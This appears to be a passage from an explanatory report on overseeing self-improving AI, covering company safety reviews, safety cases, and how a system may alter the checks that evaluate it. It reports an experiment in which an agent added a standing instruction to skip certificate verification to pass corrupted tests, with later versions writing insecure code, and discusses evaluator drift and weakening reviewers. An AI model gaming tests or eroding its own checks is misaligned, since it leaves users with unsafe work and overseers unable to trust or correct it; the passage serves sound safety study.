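OpenAI already works partly in this way. It reviews a model's safety before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. In September it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Reviews are meant for cases like this, where the same change improved the model and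 made it harder to trust.

OpenAI carried out that review itself. It has since let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement, including its rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI has also proposed that a company should have to document its safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that this is still an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

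### When the improvement process alters the checks

The weak point of staged change is that a self-improving system may change the process that checks it. Pu and colleagues describe this with a simple formula,

h = A(B, E)

where A is the learning system, E is its experience and h is the behaviour it learns. B is its inductive bias, meaning the preferences by which it chooses among behaviours that fit its experience equally well. In ordinary machine learning, the designers fix B. In recursive self-improvement, the system improves B by means of an update procedure and also revises that procedure. The revisions may affect how the system evaluates proposals, records its changes or restores an earlier version.

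Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improvement. The researchers altered the test tasks so that some websites used security certificates not issued by a trusted authority, which meant that a program that checked certificates properly would fail. The first agent therefore added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for new, harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

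The researchers themselves corrupted the test in this experiment, and the system learned from it. But the experiment shows how a faulty test can do lasting damage that correcting the test later may not undo. A test can also go wrong when nobody tampers with it. Gong and colleagues call one form of this "evaluator drift", in which the standard changes. If a system revises its test using work that earlier versions of the test approved, each revision may strengthen the same blind spots.

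In the break-even model, the threshold for harm was 8.3 when reviewers caught and undid three quarters of corruptions. If the reviewers start out that good but each round of self-improvement makes them a tenth less effective, they catch only about a third of corruptions on average over 20 periods, and the threshold falls to about 2.6. The city would probably not notice the decline, because its reports of caught errors come from the same reviewers.

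One precaution is to keep the checks where the AI can't change them. Anthropic's use of Claude to review proposed code shows why this is difficult. An automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. But Claude also writes most of the code, and a reviewer from the same family of models may miss the mistakes Claude tends to make. A different model, or a person with enough time, would make the check more independent but probably slower.

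Another precaution is to compare a revised improvement process with the old one. Pu and colleagues recommend starting two copies from the same version of a system, giving them the same resources and letting only one use the revised process. An outside evaluator then applies the same tests to the descendants of both. This would help show whether the revision caused a gain or a loss of safety. In the studies Pu and colleagues reviewed, researchers who tested reusable improvement processes looked more at gains in ability than at whether safety rules and human control remained intact.

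A check that never changes can go out of date, just as a fixed agent can. Somebody has to update the tests, and the AI may be the first to detect that one is outdated. The city could let the AI propose a new test but leave the decision to the health department, which would run both tests side by side for a year before retiring the old one.
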